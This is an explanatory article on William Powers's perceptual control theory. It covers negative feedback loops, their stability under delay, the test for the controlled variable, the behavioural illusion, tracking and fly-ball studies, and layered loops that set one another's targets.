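# Perceptual control theory: layered feedback loops as a model of goal pursuit

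## The feedback loop and the idea that behaviour controls perception

Perceptual control theory (PCT) is a theory of human and animal behaviour that William T. Powers, an American medical physicist and systems engineer, began to develop in 1953. It holds that organisms act to keep their own perceptions at internal target values, and that they make whatever movements this requires. The mechanism is the negative feedback loop, an idea from engineering. It is a closed circuit in which a difference from a target produces action that reduces the difference, as in a thermostat or cruise control. Powers proposed that the nervous system consists of many such loops, arranged in layers, with higher loops setting the targets of lower ones. Some psychologists, biologists and roboticists use the theory, but it has stayed outside the mainstream of behavioural science.

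### A driver in a crosswind

In *A brief introduction to Perceptual Control Theory*, Powers uses the example of a driver keeping a car in its lane on a straight road while gusts push it from the side. He argues that a driver in a closed car cannot sense the wind itself, and that a piece of paper blowing across the road gives no idea how hard to steer. But the driver can see the road in the windscreen. When that picture drifts to one side, the driver turns the wheel to bring it back, and turns it harder the further the picture has drifted. No mark in the scene shows where the car ought to be, so the picture of how things should look has to be in the driver's head.

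The controlled variable here is the car's position in its lane, as the driver perceives it. The perceptual signal is a signal in the driver's nervous system that represents this position, though the driver need not be aware of it. A second signal, the reference value, represents the position at which the loop keeps the car. The error is the reference value minus the perceptual signal. The output is the force the driver applies to the steering wheel in response to the error, and the gain is the amount of output per unit of error. Everything else that moves the car sideways, such as wind, the camber of the road or a soft tyre, is a disturbance. The loop closes through the car. Steering moves the car, which changes the view, which changes the error, which changes the steering. These changes all happen at the same time, with no first step.

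Powers reserves the word "control" for this arrangement. In his usage, A controls B only if A acts against whatever disturbs B. Chemists say that temperature controls the rate of a reaction, but in Powers's sense it only influences the rate, because if stirring speeds the reaction up, the temperature does not fall to slow it down again.

Powers (1979) points out in *The Nature of Robots* that a driver's steering wheel swings left and right in an apparently random pattern while the car stays within a few inches of its intended path. The variation shrinks at each stage from nerve signals to muscle tension to wheel angle to lane position, even though new disturbances enter at each stage. If the brain simply sent commands outward, the noise ought to accumulate along the way.

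Powers uses this example against two rival accounts. One treats the turn of the wheel as a response to a stimulus, such as a street sign. But the same sign would have to produce a different turn in every wind, each by just the right amount. The other account has the brain compute the muscle commands in advance from the desired path, for which it would need to know the car's mass, the grip of the tyres and the strength of a wind that it cannot measure. Powers says that if the muscle tensions of one successful drive home were recorded and played back exactly, the car would end up in someone's front yard or against a telephone pole. This second argument only works against plans that are not corrected along the way. A brain that computed a steering command, watched the result and recomputed would also get home, so the example makes a strong case that the driver needs feedback but a much weaker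 one that the driver computes nothing.

Real steering is also less continuous than the example suggests. *Unraveling Mysteries of Safe Steering with Behavioral Science*, from the Association for Psychological Science, describes Benderius and Markkula's analysis of more than 1,000 hours of driving-simulator data. Wheel corrections followed the pattern of reaching movements, in which a longer movement is faster and takes the same time, and the researchers' model could predict a driver's wheel movements before they happened. This looks more like a series of ready-made corrections than a continuous adjustment. The loop is still closed, but each correction may run largely without feedback. Powers (1978) had argued in *Quantitative Analysis of Purposive Systems* that his equations also cover intermittent action, and over several seconds the difference may not matter much.

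### Where the theory came from

Physiologists had the idea of an internal target first. Claude Bernard in the nineteenth century and Walter Cannon in the early twentieth described how the body holds quantities such as temperature and blood sugar near fixed levels, which Cannon called homeostasis. Mansell and Carey (2015), in *A perceptual control revolution?*, use glucose as an example. When blood glucose falls below the body's target, the body converts stored glycogen into glucose until the level recovers. On this view, a sugary meal is a disturbance to a regulated variable, and calling it a stimulus is misleading.

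Engineers arrived at the same structure separately. On a ferry to work in 1927, H. S. Black of Bell Labs realised that negative feedback could make telephone amplifiers almost immune to changes in their vacuum tubes (Powers, Abbott and colleagues, *Perceptual Control Theory*, 2011). The mathematician Norbert Wiener, the engineer Julian Bigelow and Arturo Rosenblueth, a co-worker of Cannon's, brought the two lines of work together in a 1943 paper. Powers drew on both Wiener's *Cybernetics* (1948) and W. Ross Ashby's *Design for a Brain* (1952).

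Powers came to *Cybernetics* in his twenties, after training in electronics in the Navy and studying physics in college. His wife, Mary Powers, recalls in the journal *Closed Loop* (1994) that he expected someone more competent to work out the idea of the nervous system as a control system, but started on it himself because he could not wait. He and the physicist Robert Kenley Clark had met through Dianetics, L. Ron Hubbard's forerunner of Scientology, and both had recently given it up. From 1954 the two men worked at the Veterans Administration Research Hospital in Chicago, where the clinical psychologist Robert McFarland joined their discussions. Powers was learning to build control systems for his job while applying the same ideas to people. Mary Powers thinks this is how he came to see that an animal has no equivalent of the dial used to set a machine's target from outside.

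The two-part article *A General Feedback Theory of Human Behavior* (Powers, Clark and McFarland, 1960) already contains the closed loop and the layers of loops. In its annotated table of references, the three reinterpret one of Wiener's diagrams, explaining that the arrow marked "input" is what they call the reference level. Powers's book *Behavior: The Control of Perception* came out in 1973, after several rewrites and at least one discarded draft. Its title reverses the behaviourist view that stimuli control behaviour, which cognitive psychologists had modified by inserting mental processes between the two. Cziko (2000), in *A Psychological Perspective on Purpose*, lists this reversal first among Powers's contributions.

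### How a goal can act before anyone reaches it

The feedback loop explains how behaviour can have a purpose without the future affecting the present. Scientists have found purpose awkward because it seems to run backwards in time. A driver turns the wheel now in order to be home in half an hour, but being at home has not happened yet, so it cannot cause the turn. One response is to drop purposes from the explanation, but the loop makes that unnecessary. Its reference value exists now, as a signal in the driver's nervous system. The nervous system compares this value with the current perception, and the driver acts on the difference, all in the present. Cziko stresses that no future state has any effect here, and that no part of the process is more mysterious than a cruise control.

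A goal can therefore guide behaviour without ever being reached. On a hill too steep for the engine to maintain 65 miles per hour, a cruise control set to that speed keeps the throttle open all the way up. The set speed explains the open throttle, but the future event of reaching that speed cannot, because it never happens. A loop can also aim only at conditions for which it has a perceptual signal, because it must compare two quantities of the same kind. Such a signal is easy to provide for speed or lane position. Cziko suggests that the same mechanism could underlie writing a book or having a successful career, but it is hard to say what the perceptual signal would be in those cases.

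### The loop at rest

The mathematics of a single loop takes two equations. Let p be the perceptual signal, r the reference value, o the output and d the disturbance, all in the same units, and let G be the gain. In the environment the effects of output and disturbance add up:

p = o + d

and the organism turns error into output:

o = G(r − p)

Putting the second into the first gives p = Gr − Gp + d. Collecting the terms in p gives

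p = (Gr + d)/(1 + G)

Powers, Abbott and colleagues derive the same result with separate constants for the sensor, the output and the environment, whose product is the gain around the whole loop. They regard the resulting equation as the most important in the theory.

Suppose r is 20 and d is −10, a steady push to the left. Without the loop, p would be −10.

| Gain G | Perceptual signal p | Error r − p | Output o |
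|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −10 | 30 | 0 |
| 1 | 5 | 15 | 15 |
| 10 | 17.3 | 2.7 | 27.3 |
| 100 | 19.7 | 0.3 | 29.7 |

The error is (r − d)/(1 + G), where G is the gain. At a gain of 1, the loop removes half of the original shortfall of 30, and at a gain of 100 it removes 99 per cent.

The disturbance appears in the first equation, which describes the environment, but not in the second, where the output depends only on r and p. Yet at a gain of 100 the output settles at 29.7, very nearly the 20 needed to match the reference value plus the 10 needed to cancel the push. If the push grows to −15, the output rises to 34.7 and p hardly moves (from 19.70 to 19.65). An onlooker who could see the wind and the steering wheel would naturally conclude that the driver was responding to the wind, but the loop never senses d. The size of the apparent response also reveals little about the driver, because at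 high gain it depends almost entirely on how strongly wind and steering each act on the car. Powers, Abbott and colleagues call this the "behavioral illusion" and think it has led psychologists to mistake control systems for stimulus-response systems.

When gain is high, losing some of it also has little effect on p. If the gain halved from 100 to 50, as it might when muscles tire, p would fall only from 19.7 to 19.4. Black wanted this property for his telephone amplifiers.

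In this equation some error remains however high the gain, because without error there would be no output. Powers and colleagues wrote in 1960 that, under a disturbance, the remaining error is just sufficient to keep the output where it has to be. They also held that in an environment that offers no resistance, the error vanishes and the output falls to zero. This is true of a car on a windless day, which stays where the driver has steered it after the steering stops, but not of the equation above, where p depends on the output at that moment. With no disturbance and a gain of 100, p still settles at 19.8. The effects of steering accumulate over time in the car's position, while the equation describes only the resting state and leaves out any such accumulation.

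### Delay, gain and accumulation

Higher gain means smaller error, but every real loop has a delay, which limits how high the gain can usefully go. Suppose that the output follows the rule o = G(r − p), but that each perception arrives one step late. Start with no output, r at 20, d at −10 and a gain of 100. The first error is 30, so the output jumps to 3,000 and p to 2,990. The next error is −2,970 and the next output −297,000. The algebra still gives a resting point of 19.7, but the loop never reaches it. In this crude version, any gain above 1 makes the swings grow. Powers warned the readers of *The Nature of Robots* that a simulation in which stimulus and response strictly alternate would most likely oscillate violently.

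One remedy is to let the output build up gradually. Let it accumulate at a rate k per unit of error, so that an error of 2 raises the output by 2k every second for as long as the error lasts. Without delay the error then dies away smoothly, and faster for a larger k. Now add a delay τ between a change in p and its effect on the output. For constant r and d, the error e obeys

de/dt = −k e(t − τ)

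and this loop is stable only if kτ is below π/2, or about 1.57.

The limit is the point at which a swing keeps itself going. Accumulation by itself makes the output lag a quarter of a cycle behind the error. If the delay adds another quarter, the correction comes half a cycle late and adds to the swing it should oppose. For a swing of angular frequency ω, this happens when ωτ = π/2. The swing stays the same size if the late correction is exactly as large as the error, which for an accumulator means ω = k. Together, these conditions put the boundary at kτ = π/2, where each full swing lasts four times the delay. Below the boundary, swings die out, and when kτ is below about 0.37 (1/e), the loop can settle without oscillating.

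Delay mainly disrupts fast corrections. Course notes from MIT OpenCourseWare consider a simple sluggish system under proportional control, which is stable at every positive gain when there is no delay. They show that a delay leaves the size of an oscillation passing round the loop unchanged but makes it lag by an amount that grows with its frequency. The practical advice is therefore to keep the loop slow. Dawson (2007), in *Recitation 23*, also from an MIT course, pairs a gain of 50 per second with a delay of about 16 milliseconds, which puts the product of gain and delay, kτ, at half its limiting value. *Control Theory Tutorial* uses a gain of 5 to show how delay disrupts a loop of this kind, and at that gain the limit is a delay of 0.31 time units.

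People have such delays too. Powers, Abbott and colleagues fitted a loop to one minute of a person following a moving target with a computer mouse, and report that the best-fitting delay is usually about 133 milliseconds. (An accumulating loop with that delay would need k below about 12 per second to stay stable.) The person's tracking error was 10 per cent of the target's range. The model's mouse movements differed from the person's by 3.6 per cent, or by 6 per cent with the delay fixed at zero. Citing Karl Lashley, they present this as a reply to the old objection that feedback is too slow to explain behaviour. The reply is a good one for tracking, since a loop with a realistic delay stays stable and moves much as the person does. It does not cover movements that last only a tenth of a second, because a correction with this delay would come too late.

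Accumulation also removes the leftover error. An output proportional to the present error needs some error to sustain it, but an accumulated output stops changing and keeps its level when the error reaches zero. The loop is therefore at rest only when k(r − p) is zero, so p equals r exactly. In the earlier example, the output climbs to 30 and stays there, with p at 20, for any k that keeps the loop stable. The error disappears only if the disturbance is constant. If the push to the left grows by 1 unit every second, the output must grow at the same rate to match it, which requires a constant error of 1/k.

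Powers mostly set aside the question of stability. In 1960, he and his co-authors wrote that they would give up on the spot if they had to design a many-layered system that did not oscillate or lock itself in conflict. They instead assumed stability because people are normally stable. The 1978 paper makes a similar assumption and ignores transients. This is reasonable for describing a person who already steers well, but the steady-state equation cannot explain why the person is steady. Anyone who builds such a system, in a simulation or a robot, has to work out how to make it stable.

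### Search, planning, world models and policies

The driver's loop works without some of the things people often think purposeful behaviour needs. Search means generating several possible actions or plans, evaluating each, and choosing among them. Planning means deciding on steps or intended results before carrying them out. A world model is internal structure that mirrors how the environment behaves and lets a system predict it. A policy is the rule that turns observations into actions, and in machine learning it is usually a trained network.

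By these definitions, o = G(r − p) with r fixed is a policy, and about as simple as a policy can be. It involves no planning, and no search either, since each error yields one output with no alternatives to compare. Whether it contains a world model is debatable, because its gain must have the right sign and a suitable size for this particular car.

Planning has a place in PCT. Powers holds that a driver on the way home plans perceptions, such as a smooth left turn followed by a straight stretch in lane, and that the loop then finds whatever steering produces them. Mansell and Carey describe an "imagination mode", in which a control unit treats a remembered perception as if it were a present one. They count mental imagery and expectation as uses of this mode, but grant that simulating the future is not the fundamental nature of the architecture. To search, the driver would have to imagine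 several routes home in this way and compare them, not just run through one.

### Input, output and who sets the target

None of the mathematics is unique to PCT. Powers objected to the way the loop was labelled, which he thought had misled psychologists for thirty years. In Wiener's diagram, an arrow marked "input" enters on the left and one marked "output" leaves on the right. Powers argued in 1978 that readers in the life sciences took the input for a sensory stimulus, when it is really the reference value. The senses belong on the return path, and the output arrow stands for side effects that play no part in the loop.

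In PCT, a system controls its input. A cruise control holds steady only the speedometer signal that it compares with the set speed. An engineer will say that it controls its output, the speed of the car, which does no harm when the speedometer is accurate. Cziko observes that a steady speed lets one predict how long a journey will take but not how much fuel it will use, because the fuel supply has to vary with hills and headwinds. The choice of words matters more when the speedometer is wrong. If it reads 10 per cent high, a cruise control set to 65 keeps the reading at 65 while the car travels at 59. Raising the gain only keeps the faulty reading closer to 65, because the loop corrects for wind and hills but not for errors in its sensor.

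Powers, Abbott and colleagues demonstrate something similar in people. A participant uses a mouse to steer a white dot around a rectangle on a screen, while the program changes the relation between mouse and dot so that the hand travels in an almost perfect circle. The researchers report that participants are never aware of the circle and still have the impression of having moved in a rectangle after being told the truth. They give no counts, so this is more an illustration to try at home than an experiment. But it shows what "controlling perception" means, because participants keep the dot they see on the rectangle by making whatever hand movements that requires.

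The other change is that the reference value comes from within the person, whereas a user sets it on a thermostat or a cruise control. A speed-limit sign or a passenger's request reaches a driver only through the senses, as one more perception, and Cziko notes that the driver may even speed up to annoy the passenger. Powers makes the same point about laboratory tracking tasks. The experimenter calls the gap between cursor and mark the "error", but it is an error for the subject only if the subject has adopted the experimenter's target. The subject could just as well keep the cursor a fixed distance to one side of the mark.

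As far as the equations go, all this is relabelling, but in practice it changes what a researcher has to find out. The engineer who built the cruise control knows which variable it controls and at what value, having chosen both. Someone watching an animal knows neither and cannot work them out from its movements, because the movements change with every disturbance.

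## How to find out which variable a system controls

To find out which variable an animal is controlling, an observer has to interfere. Powers proposed disturbing a variable that the animal may be controlling and checking whether the variable changes as much as it would if the animal were not controlling it. PCT researchers call this the test for the controlled variable.

### The test

The procedure has six steps:

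1. Guess a variable that the system might control, and find a way to measure it. For a driver, this might be the car's distance from the kerb.
2. Disturb the variable gently. A push that overwhelms the system will make a controlled variable look uncontrolled.
3. Work out how far the variable would move if the system did nothing to oppose the disturbance.
4. Compare this with how far it does move. If the two agree, drop the guess. If the variable moves much less than expected, look for the action that is cancelling the disturbance.
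5. Stop the system from sensing the variable. If the guess is right, control should fail.
6. Repeat with other guesses that fit the results so far, using disturbances that would affect one of them but not the others.

The third step requires some physics. Its weight and brakes keep a parked car from moving much when someone leans on it, and an experimenter who allows for them will find that the car moves exactly as far as expected. Richard Marken, a psychologist whom Powers mentored, discusses a similar case, a weight hanging on a spring, in a comment on the ecological psychologist Andrew Wilson's blog post *A Quick Review and Analysis of Perceptual Control Theory* (2016). A steady pull has its full effect on the weight, which goes back only when the pull stops, whereas a controlled variable stays near its reference value while the pull continues.

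In 1978, Powers tried the test on people at a computer. Four short bars of light moved up and down side by side on a screen, each under its own random disturbance. A single handle moved all four, the first and third in one direction and the second and fourth in the other. Powers asked the participant to pick one bar and hold it steady. An observer cannot tell which bar the participant picked from the handle's movements alone, because they affect every bar equally.

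To find the chosen bar, Powers compared how much each bar varied with how much it would vary if handle and disturbance were unrelated. In that case their variances add, so if each contributes a variance of 100, an uncontrolled bar should have a variance of about 200. A bar the participant holds steady might have a variance of 4. Powers expressed this comparison as a "stability factor", which is zero if a bar varies as much as expected and negative if it varies less. Controlled bars typically had factors between −4 and −9. Uncontrolled bars had factors between −1 and 1 in short runs, and close to 0 in ten-minute runs. The participant lost control of the chosen bar when Powers covered it with a strip of cardboard, but covering the others had no effect.

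Powers then asked participants to hold some other aspect of the display constant, without saying which. Most were baffled at first, and some stayed baffled until he gave them broad hints. Eventually most saw that they could keep the first and fourth bars level with each other while both moved, or keep three bars in a straight line. He counted at least 16 things a participant could control with this handle, though only one at a time.

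The test can pick out any of these, but only if the experimenter thinks to check for it. Suppose someone is keeping the first and fourth bars level, and the experimenter checks only single bars. If the disturbances are equally strong, those two bars will have about a third of the expected variance. This gives a stability factor well within the range that Powers found for uncontrolled bars in short runs, so the experimenter would probably conclude that the participant was controlling nothing.

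Sometimes the early steps leave two candidates for the controlled variable. In pursuit tracking, a person uses a mouse to keep a cursor level with a target that moves up and down. The person seems to control the vertical distance between the two, but could instead be controlling the slope of an imaginary line joining them, which is zero whenever the distance is zero. An experimenter can test this by moving the cursor's track sideways, farther from the target's. The same vertical distance then produces a shallower slope, so a loop that controls slope has less error to act on and should track less well. Tracking should not change if the loop controls distance.

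Two people tried this at separations of up to 20 centimetres, and both tracked worse as the separation grew. A simulated loop that controlled slope reproduced the decline with a squared correlation of 0.99, compared with 0.51 for a loop that controlled distance. This is good evidence against the simplest distance model, but two people is a very small sample, and vertical distance may just be harder to judge when the target is further from the cursor.

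### The behavioural illusion

The usual experiment, in which a researcher changes something in the surroundings and records the response, is open to the same illusion as watching a driver in the wind. Let g be the function that gives the output's effect on the controlled variable, and h the function that gives the disturbance's effect. Then

p = g(o) + h(d)

If control is good, p stays close to the reference value r, so g(o) must be close to r − h(d), and

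o ≈ g⁻¹(r − h(d))

Here g⁻¹, the inverse of g, gives the output needed for a particular effect. Only r on the right-hand side belongs to the organism. The functions g and h, which describe the environment, determine the shape of the relation between disturbance and action.

Powers demonstrated this with a handle whose effect on a single bar was not proportional to its movement. Relative to the handle's distance from the centre, the effect was a third as large near the centre as at the edges. If full travel counts as 1, the function g(o) = o/3 + 2o³/3 fits this description. Moving the handle halfway then shifts the bar by only a quarter of its range, so a participant must move the handle by 0.5 to cancel a disturbance of 0.25, but only by 1 to cancel a disturbance of 1. The computer program therefore produces a curve of handle position against disturbance that is steep for small disturbances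 and flatter for large ones. An experimenter who attributed the curve to the participants might report that people are especially sensitive to small disturbances. Powers's participants followed the curve closely while keeping the bar within about 2 per cent of full scale, and most noticed nothing different about the handle.

In a more extreme version, the handle worked backwards near the centre, so corrections there made the error worse. A few participants complained that the handle was broken, but they all learned to jump across this region to the next stable position. A simulated control system did the same whether Powers made its response to error linear or non-linear, so the curve does not even distinguish between these two kinds of organism.

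Powers's animal example is a rat that gets one food pellet for every n presses of a lever. If the rat controls its rate of food at r pellets a minute, it has to press nr times a minute, so it presses more when n rises. If the experimenter also drops d free pellets a minute into the dish, pressing should fall to n(r − d) times a minute and stop when d reaches r. With n = 10 and r = 2, the rat presses 20 times a minute, or 10 times if it gets one free pellet a minute. Powers says that both effects match what experimenters have observed, though he allows that on extreme schedules the effort itself becomes a disturbance. If he is right, experiments of this kind reveal the rat's reference value for food and little else.

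Correlations can mislead too. In Powers's experiments, the handle's correlation with the disturbance was normally above 0.99, although participants could sense the disturbance only through the bar. The handle's correlation with the bar was normally below 0.1. According to an article in The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, PCT predicts that input and output will have no reliable statistical relationship.

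In a loop that accumulates its output, the error determines the handle's speed and direction but not its position. When something keeps wandering back and forth, its position and velocity are uncorrelated in the long run. The correlation between the positions of the bar and the handle is therefore near zero, even if the handle's movement depends only on the bar. Plotting the bar's position against the handle's velocity should reveal the relationship.

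Powers concluded that the basis of experimental psychology fails when the subject is a control system of this kind. He also thought it impossible under normal circumstances to find an organism whose behaviour did not affect its own input. But in many experiments, behaviour has almost no effect on the input. For example, pressing a key to classify a word that has already left the screen cannot change the word. The illusion occurs only when an action affects the variable guiding it, with high gain, and for long enough for the loop to settle.

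The illusion is also incomplete, because the equation assumes perfect control. Real people react late and leave some error uncorrected, and both the delay and the remaining error depend on what happens inside them. A researcher who wants to know how someone tracks a target can therefore learn more from the small mistakes than from the large movements that cancel the disturbance.

### Tracking a target

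Tracking supplies most of the quantitative evidence for PCT, because the experimenter knows the disturbance and can measure everything else outside the person. The standard model has three lines, which a computer works through again and again:

p = C(t − τ) − T(t − τ)

e = r − p

C_new = C_old + G e Δt

C is the position of the cursor, T is the position of the target, and Δt is the length of one time step. This is the accumulating loop with a delay τ and G in place of the rate k. The loop controls the distance between cursor and target, and r is zero if the person wants to keep the cursor level with the target.

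When this model follows the same target movements as a person, its cursor differs from the person's by about 4 per cent of the range of movement. Adding a small damping term, which makes the accumulated output leak away, reduces the difference to the 3.6 per cent that Powers, Abbott and colleagues reported.

*A systematic evaluation of the evidence for perceptual control theory in tracking* (2020) reviews such studies. Of the 193 articles its search found, 13 met the criteria, with 53 participants in total. The review concludes that people act against disturbances and track to their own reference values, which differ between individuals. It also finds that layered models can simulate more complex tracking, as Marken had done with two levels. None of the studies modelled the theory's learning process, and they covered a limited range of tracking conditions.

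Four participants per study may be enough, because PCT researchers fit a separate model to each person instead of averaging across people. A bigger limitation is that the review included only studies that simulated tracking with a PCT model, so it can show that these models fit but not that they fit better than others. It recommends model comparisons as a priority for future work.

### Could a fitted model match anything?

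A common objection to these results is that the researcher adjusts the model's parameters until it fits. This objection has some force against another of Marken's models, which concerned mistakes in writing prescriptions. He fitted its four adjustable speeds to four error rates. The match was nearly perfect, but such a model could have matched almost any four rates, so the match is no evidence for it. Marken has replied that he only wanted to show that a control model could plausibly explain why skilled people make such mistakes so rarely.

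Tracking provides more data. The computer in Powers's 1978 experiments updated the bar 60 times a second for a minute, for a total of 3,600 positions. Neighbouring positions are nearly identical, however, because Powers limited the disturbance to about 0.2 cycles per second. A minute of that signal contains only about 24 independent values (twice the bandwidth times the duration). That is still several times the number of parameters in the model, which has a delay, a gain, a reference value and perhaps damping.

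A more serious problem is that any two systems that track well will move in much the same way. This is another case of the behavioural illusion, and here it weakens the evidence for PCT. Powers's participants kept the bar within about 2 per cent of its reference position, so a perfect mirror image of the disturbance would match their handle movements to within about 2 per cent, without any model of the person. A correlation of 0.99 between a model and a person may therefore show only that both track well.

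A fairer test compares the model with a perfect tracker. In the run that Powers, Abbott and colleagues reported, a perfect tracker would have missed the person's cursor by 10 per cent, which was the person's own tracking error, while the model missed it by 3.6 per cent. If the two figures are on the same scale, the model accounts for about 87 per cent of the person's squared error (1 − 0.36²), or 64 per cent with the delay fixed at zero. So the model reproduces most of the person's mistakes as well as the successes. Much of the error it reproduces is probably lag, though, and another model with a similar lag might do just as well.

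The standard model does badly when the target is predictable. With an irregular target, people's cursors run about 180 to 200 milliseconds behind, but this lag shrinks or disappears when the target moves back and forth in a regular wave. Many researchers conclude that the brain predicts where the target is going. In *Sensorimotor delays in tracking may be compensated by negative feedback control*, Parker, Weightman and colleagues (2020) suggest that people instead perceive a moving target as further along its path than it is, by an amount that depends on its velocity. A loop that controls this shifted position can keep up without a separate predictive model.

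The proposal is simpler than a probabilistic model of the world, but the perceptual signal now includes a modest form of prediction, extrapolation from velocity. The proposal also keeps the feedback loop by changing the variable it controls. If researchers can do this whenever a model fails, no single failure can refute the theory. Parker and colleagues guarded against this by fitting the standard and revised models to some trials and testing them on others. A change that only helps to fit noise in the first set should not improve predictions for the second.

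Researchers can also test whether a model's fitted parameters describe the person or only a single run. Parker, Tyson and colleagues (2017), in *Perceptual control models of pursuit manual tracking demonstrate individual specificity*, report that the parameters are specific to individuals and consistent over time. *Why Do We Need Computational Models of Psychological Change and Recovery* describes this as a "control profile" that reliably distinguishes people, at least in simple motor tasks. This answers the objection that the model is fitting noise, but it doesn't rule out rival models, whose parameters could also be stable.

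Models that are equally accurate overall sometimes differ in their detailed movements. In the experiment with the separated tracks, the distance model could match the decline in accuracy if it ignored small distances. This took four extra parameters to set the size of the ignored zone for each wider separation. But the model's cursor then stayed at a constant distance from the target, whereas the participants' cursors wandered around it. The slope model, with a little random noise added, wandered in the same way and fitted the participants' movements better. A distance model with noise that grew with the separation would have been a stronger competitor.

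Other models of tracking have been tested against results from a separate task. *Putting perception into action with inverse optimal control for continuous psychophysics* models a tracker who balances accuracy against the effort of moving, and whose vision is imperfect and movements are variable. Fitting this model to earlier data from three people who followed a blurred blob with a mouse gives an estimate of how uncertain they were about the blob's position. In a separate task, people only judged the blob's position. The model's estimates matched the results of that task more closely than estimates from a model that ignored effort. This supports the model because it was not fitted to the second task. The three-line PCT model cannot make such a prediction because it has no term for visual uncertainty.

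### Catching a fly ball

Baseball offers a less artificial case. A fielder has to run to where a high ball will come down, and PCT asks which perception the fielder controls on the way. One candidate comes from the geometry of the ball's flight. Suppose that the fielder is already standing where the ball will land, and ignore air resistance. Let L be the duration of the flight, v the ball's horizontal speed and a the acceleration due to gravity. At time t the ball is at height ½at(L − t) and at a horizontal distance v(L − t) from the fielder. The tangent of the angle at which the fielder looks up is the ratio of the two:

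at / 2v

When a fielder is standing where a fly ball will land, the ball's image rises at a constant rate in the fielder's view. The rise slows down if the ball will land in front of the fielder and speeds up if it will land behind. A fielder can therefore reach the right place by running forward when the rise slows and backward when it speeds up, without working out where that place is. Researchers call this strategy optical acceleration cancellation.

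A second candidate is the linear optical trajectory. On this account, the fielder runs so that the ball's image follows a straight line. Marken's models instead use the image's vertical velocity and sideways displacement.

These candidates are hard to tell apart by watching people catch ordinary fly balls. A fielder who holds the image's velocity constant also keeps its acceleration at zero. Wilson notes that Marken's simulated fielder produces straight optical paths while controlling velocity, so a straight path could be a side effect of velocity control. A disturbance in mid-flight would help. If something slows the rising image, a fielder who controls velocity should run to restore the image's earlier speed, whereas one who controls acceleration need only stop that speed from changing further.

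Toy helicopters fly irregularly, so they provide many such disturbances. In the comments on Wilson's post, Marken reports that people chasing the helicopters produced optical paths that were far from straight, and that his velocity model fitted their running better than either rival model. The data came from Dennis Shaffer, who helped develop the straight-line account and later proposed a version with several straight segments, which Marken dismisses as curve fitting.

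The helicopter results are evidence against the idea that people control a single straight line. People controlling one should have opposed the disturbances to it, provided they could run fast enough. The evidence for velocity over acceleration is less secure because it depends on how well Marken's own model fits. Wilson thinks people control the trajectory and doubts that the velocity account can replace the other two.

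Subjects don't need instructions for the test, so researchers can also use it on animals. Bell and Pellis (2011) applied it to rats protecting their food from other rats, and there are similar studies of posture in crickets and parenting in chimpanzees. If a rat is controlling its distance from an approaching thief, rather than making a fixed response, its sidestep should change with the speed and direction of the approach while the distance stays much the same. The experimenter doesn't need to see inside the system either, so the same procedure could be used on a trained neural network.

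### Where the guesses come from

The test can reject a guess about the controlled variable but provides no way to generate one. This is the main complaint of ecological psychologists, who study what a moving animal can learn about its surroundings from light, sound and other stimulation. Wilson agrees that behaviour depends on closed loops but doubts that they need an internal representation of the goal. He objects that PCT has no theory of which perceptual information is available in a given task, so modellers can choose whatever variable fits.

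His main example is an experiment in which people turned two flags by moving their hands. They could make the flags rotate symmetrically or in opposition even though their hand movements were not coordinated. Marken's model, which controls the relative angle of the flags, reproduces this. But when people rotate the flags in opposition and speed up, they often switch to rotating them symmetrically, which the model does not do. Wilson regards this switch as a defining feature of rhythmic coordination. He says people perceive the relation between two movements through their relative direction, and that Geoff Bingham's model, which is built on that idea, does produce the switch.

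Marken replies that PCT needs no theory of information, and that researchers should judge a theory by how well it accounts for the data. He doubts that Bingham's model could produce coordinated flags from uncoordinated hands, but Wilson says it can. In the same exchange, Warren Mansell argues that PCT is a general theory of how behaviour works, and that researchers must identify the controlled variables separately for each task.

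Mansell's answer is reasonable, but he concedes much of Wilson's point. *Why Do We Need Computational Models of Psychological Change and Recovery* quotes a description of the test by Mansell and a colleague, in which the experimenter must first characterise the perceptual information available to the participant. Ecological psychologists do this work, and PCT gives little guidance on how to do it in a new task. But experimenters must still disturb a variable to find out whether people control it. For example, the geometry of a ball's flight shows that optical acceleration would be useful to a fielder, but not whether fielders control it.

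## How higher loops set the targets of lower loops

When someone pushes down on a person's raised forearm, a muscle lengthens, a spinal reflex makes it contract, and the arm comes back up. The reflex is a negative feedback loop that keeps the muscle near a set length, its reference value. Yet the person can still lower the arm at will. Powers and the Russian physiologist Nikolai Bernstein separately puzzled over this, and both concluded that the nervous system controls movement in layers. In Powers's version, the brain changes the reflex's reference value instead of overpowering the reflex or switching it off, and the reflex then moves the arm.

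The equation for a loop at rest, p = (Gr + d)/(1 + G), shows why changing a reflex's reference value moves a limb more effectively than adding force. Suppose the reflex has a gain of 9. If the brain added 10 units of push, the reflex would resist it like any other disturbance, and the limb would move by only 1 unit. If the brain instead changes the reference value by 10, the limb moves by 9, and the reflex continues to resist disturbances in the new position. At a gain of 1, either method would move the limb by 5 units, so the advantage depends on the reflex being reasonably strong.

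### Perceptions on the way up, targets on the way down

In PCT, most loops get their reference values from higher loops. The lowest loops sense and affect physical quantities such as muscle length. A higher loop combines the perceptual signals of several lower loops into one signal, which it compares with its own reference value. Its output helps set the reference values of the loops below. When several higher loops send output to the same lower loop, the sum of their outputs sets its reference value. Marken (1990), in *Spreadsheet analysis of a hierarchical control system model of behavior*, describes the lower loops as the environment of the higher ones.

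A reference value specifies a perception, not a movement. When a car drifts to the left, the driver's lane-keeping loop might set a new target for the felt angle of the steering wheel. Loops in the arms then supply whatever force brings the wheel to that angle. The force depends on how stiff the steering is and how tired the arms are, but the lane-keeping loop needs no information about either.

### Two goals at once

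Suppose that two lower loops control the perceptions p₁ and p₂, the heights of two hands holding a tray. Two higher loops control the sum p₁ + p₂, which reflects the height of the tray, and the difference p₁ − p₂, which reflects its tilt. The target is 10 for the sum and 2 for the difference. Each higher loop accumulates its error, giving an output u for the sum and v for the difference, and these outputs set the lower targets:

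r₁ = u + v

r₂ = u − v

Assume that the lower loops are fast enough to keep p₁ and p₂ equal to r₁ and r₂. If u and v start at zero and each step adds a quarter of the error, the system behaves like this:

| Step | u | v | p₁ | p₂ | Sum | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 2.50 | 0.50 | 3.00 | 2.00 | 5.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 3.75 | 0.75 | 4.50 | 3.00 | 7.50 | 1.50 |
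| 3 | 4.38 | 0.88 | 5.25 | 3.50 | 8.75 | 1.75 |
| At rest | 5 | 1 | 6 | 4 | 10 | 2 |

Each higher loop keeps changing its output until its own error is gone. No part of the system calculates the heights 6 and 4 in advance, although solving two simultaneous equations would give them.

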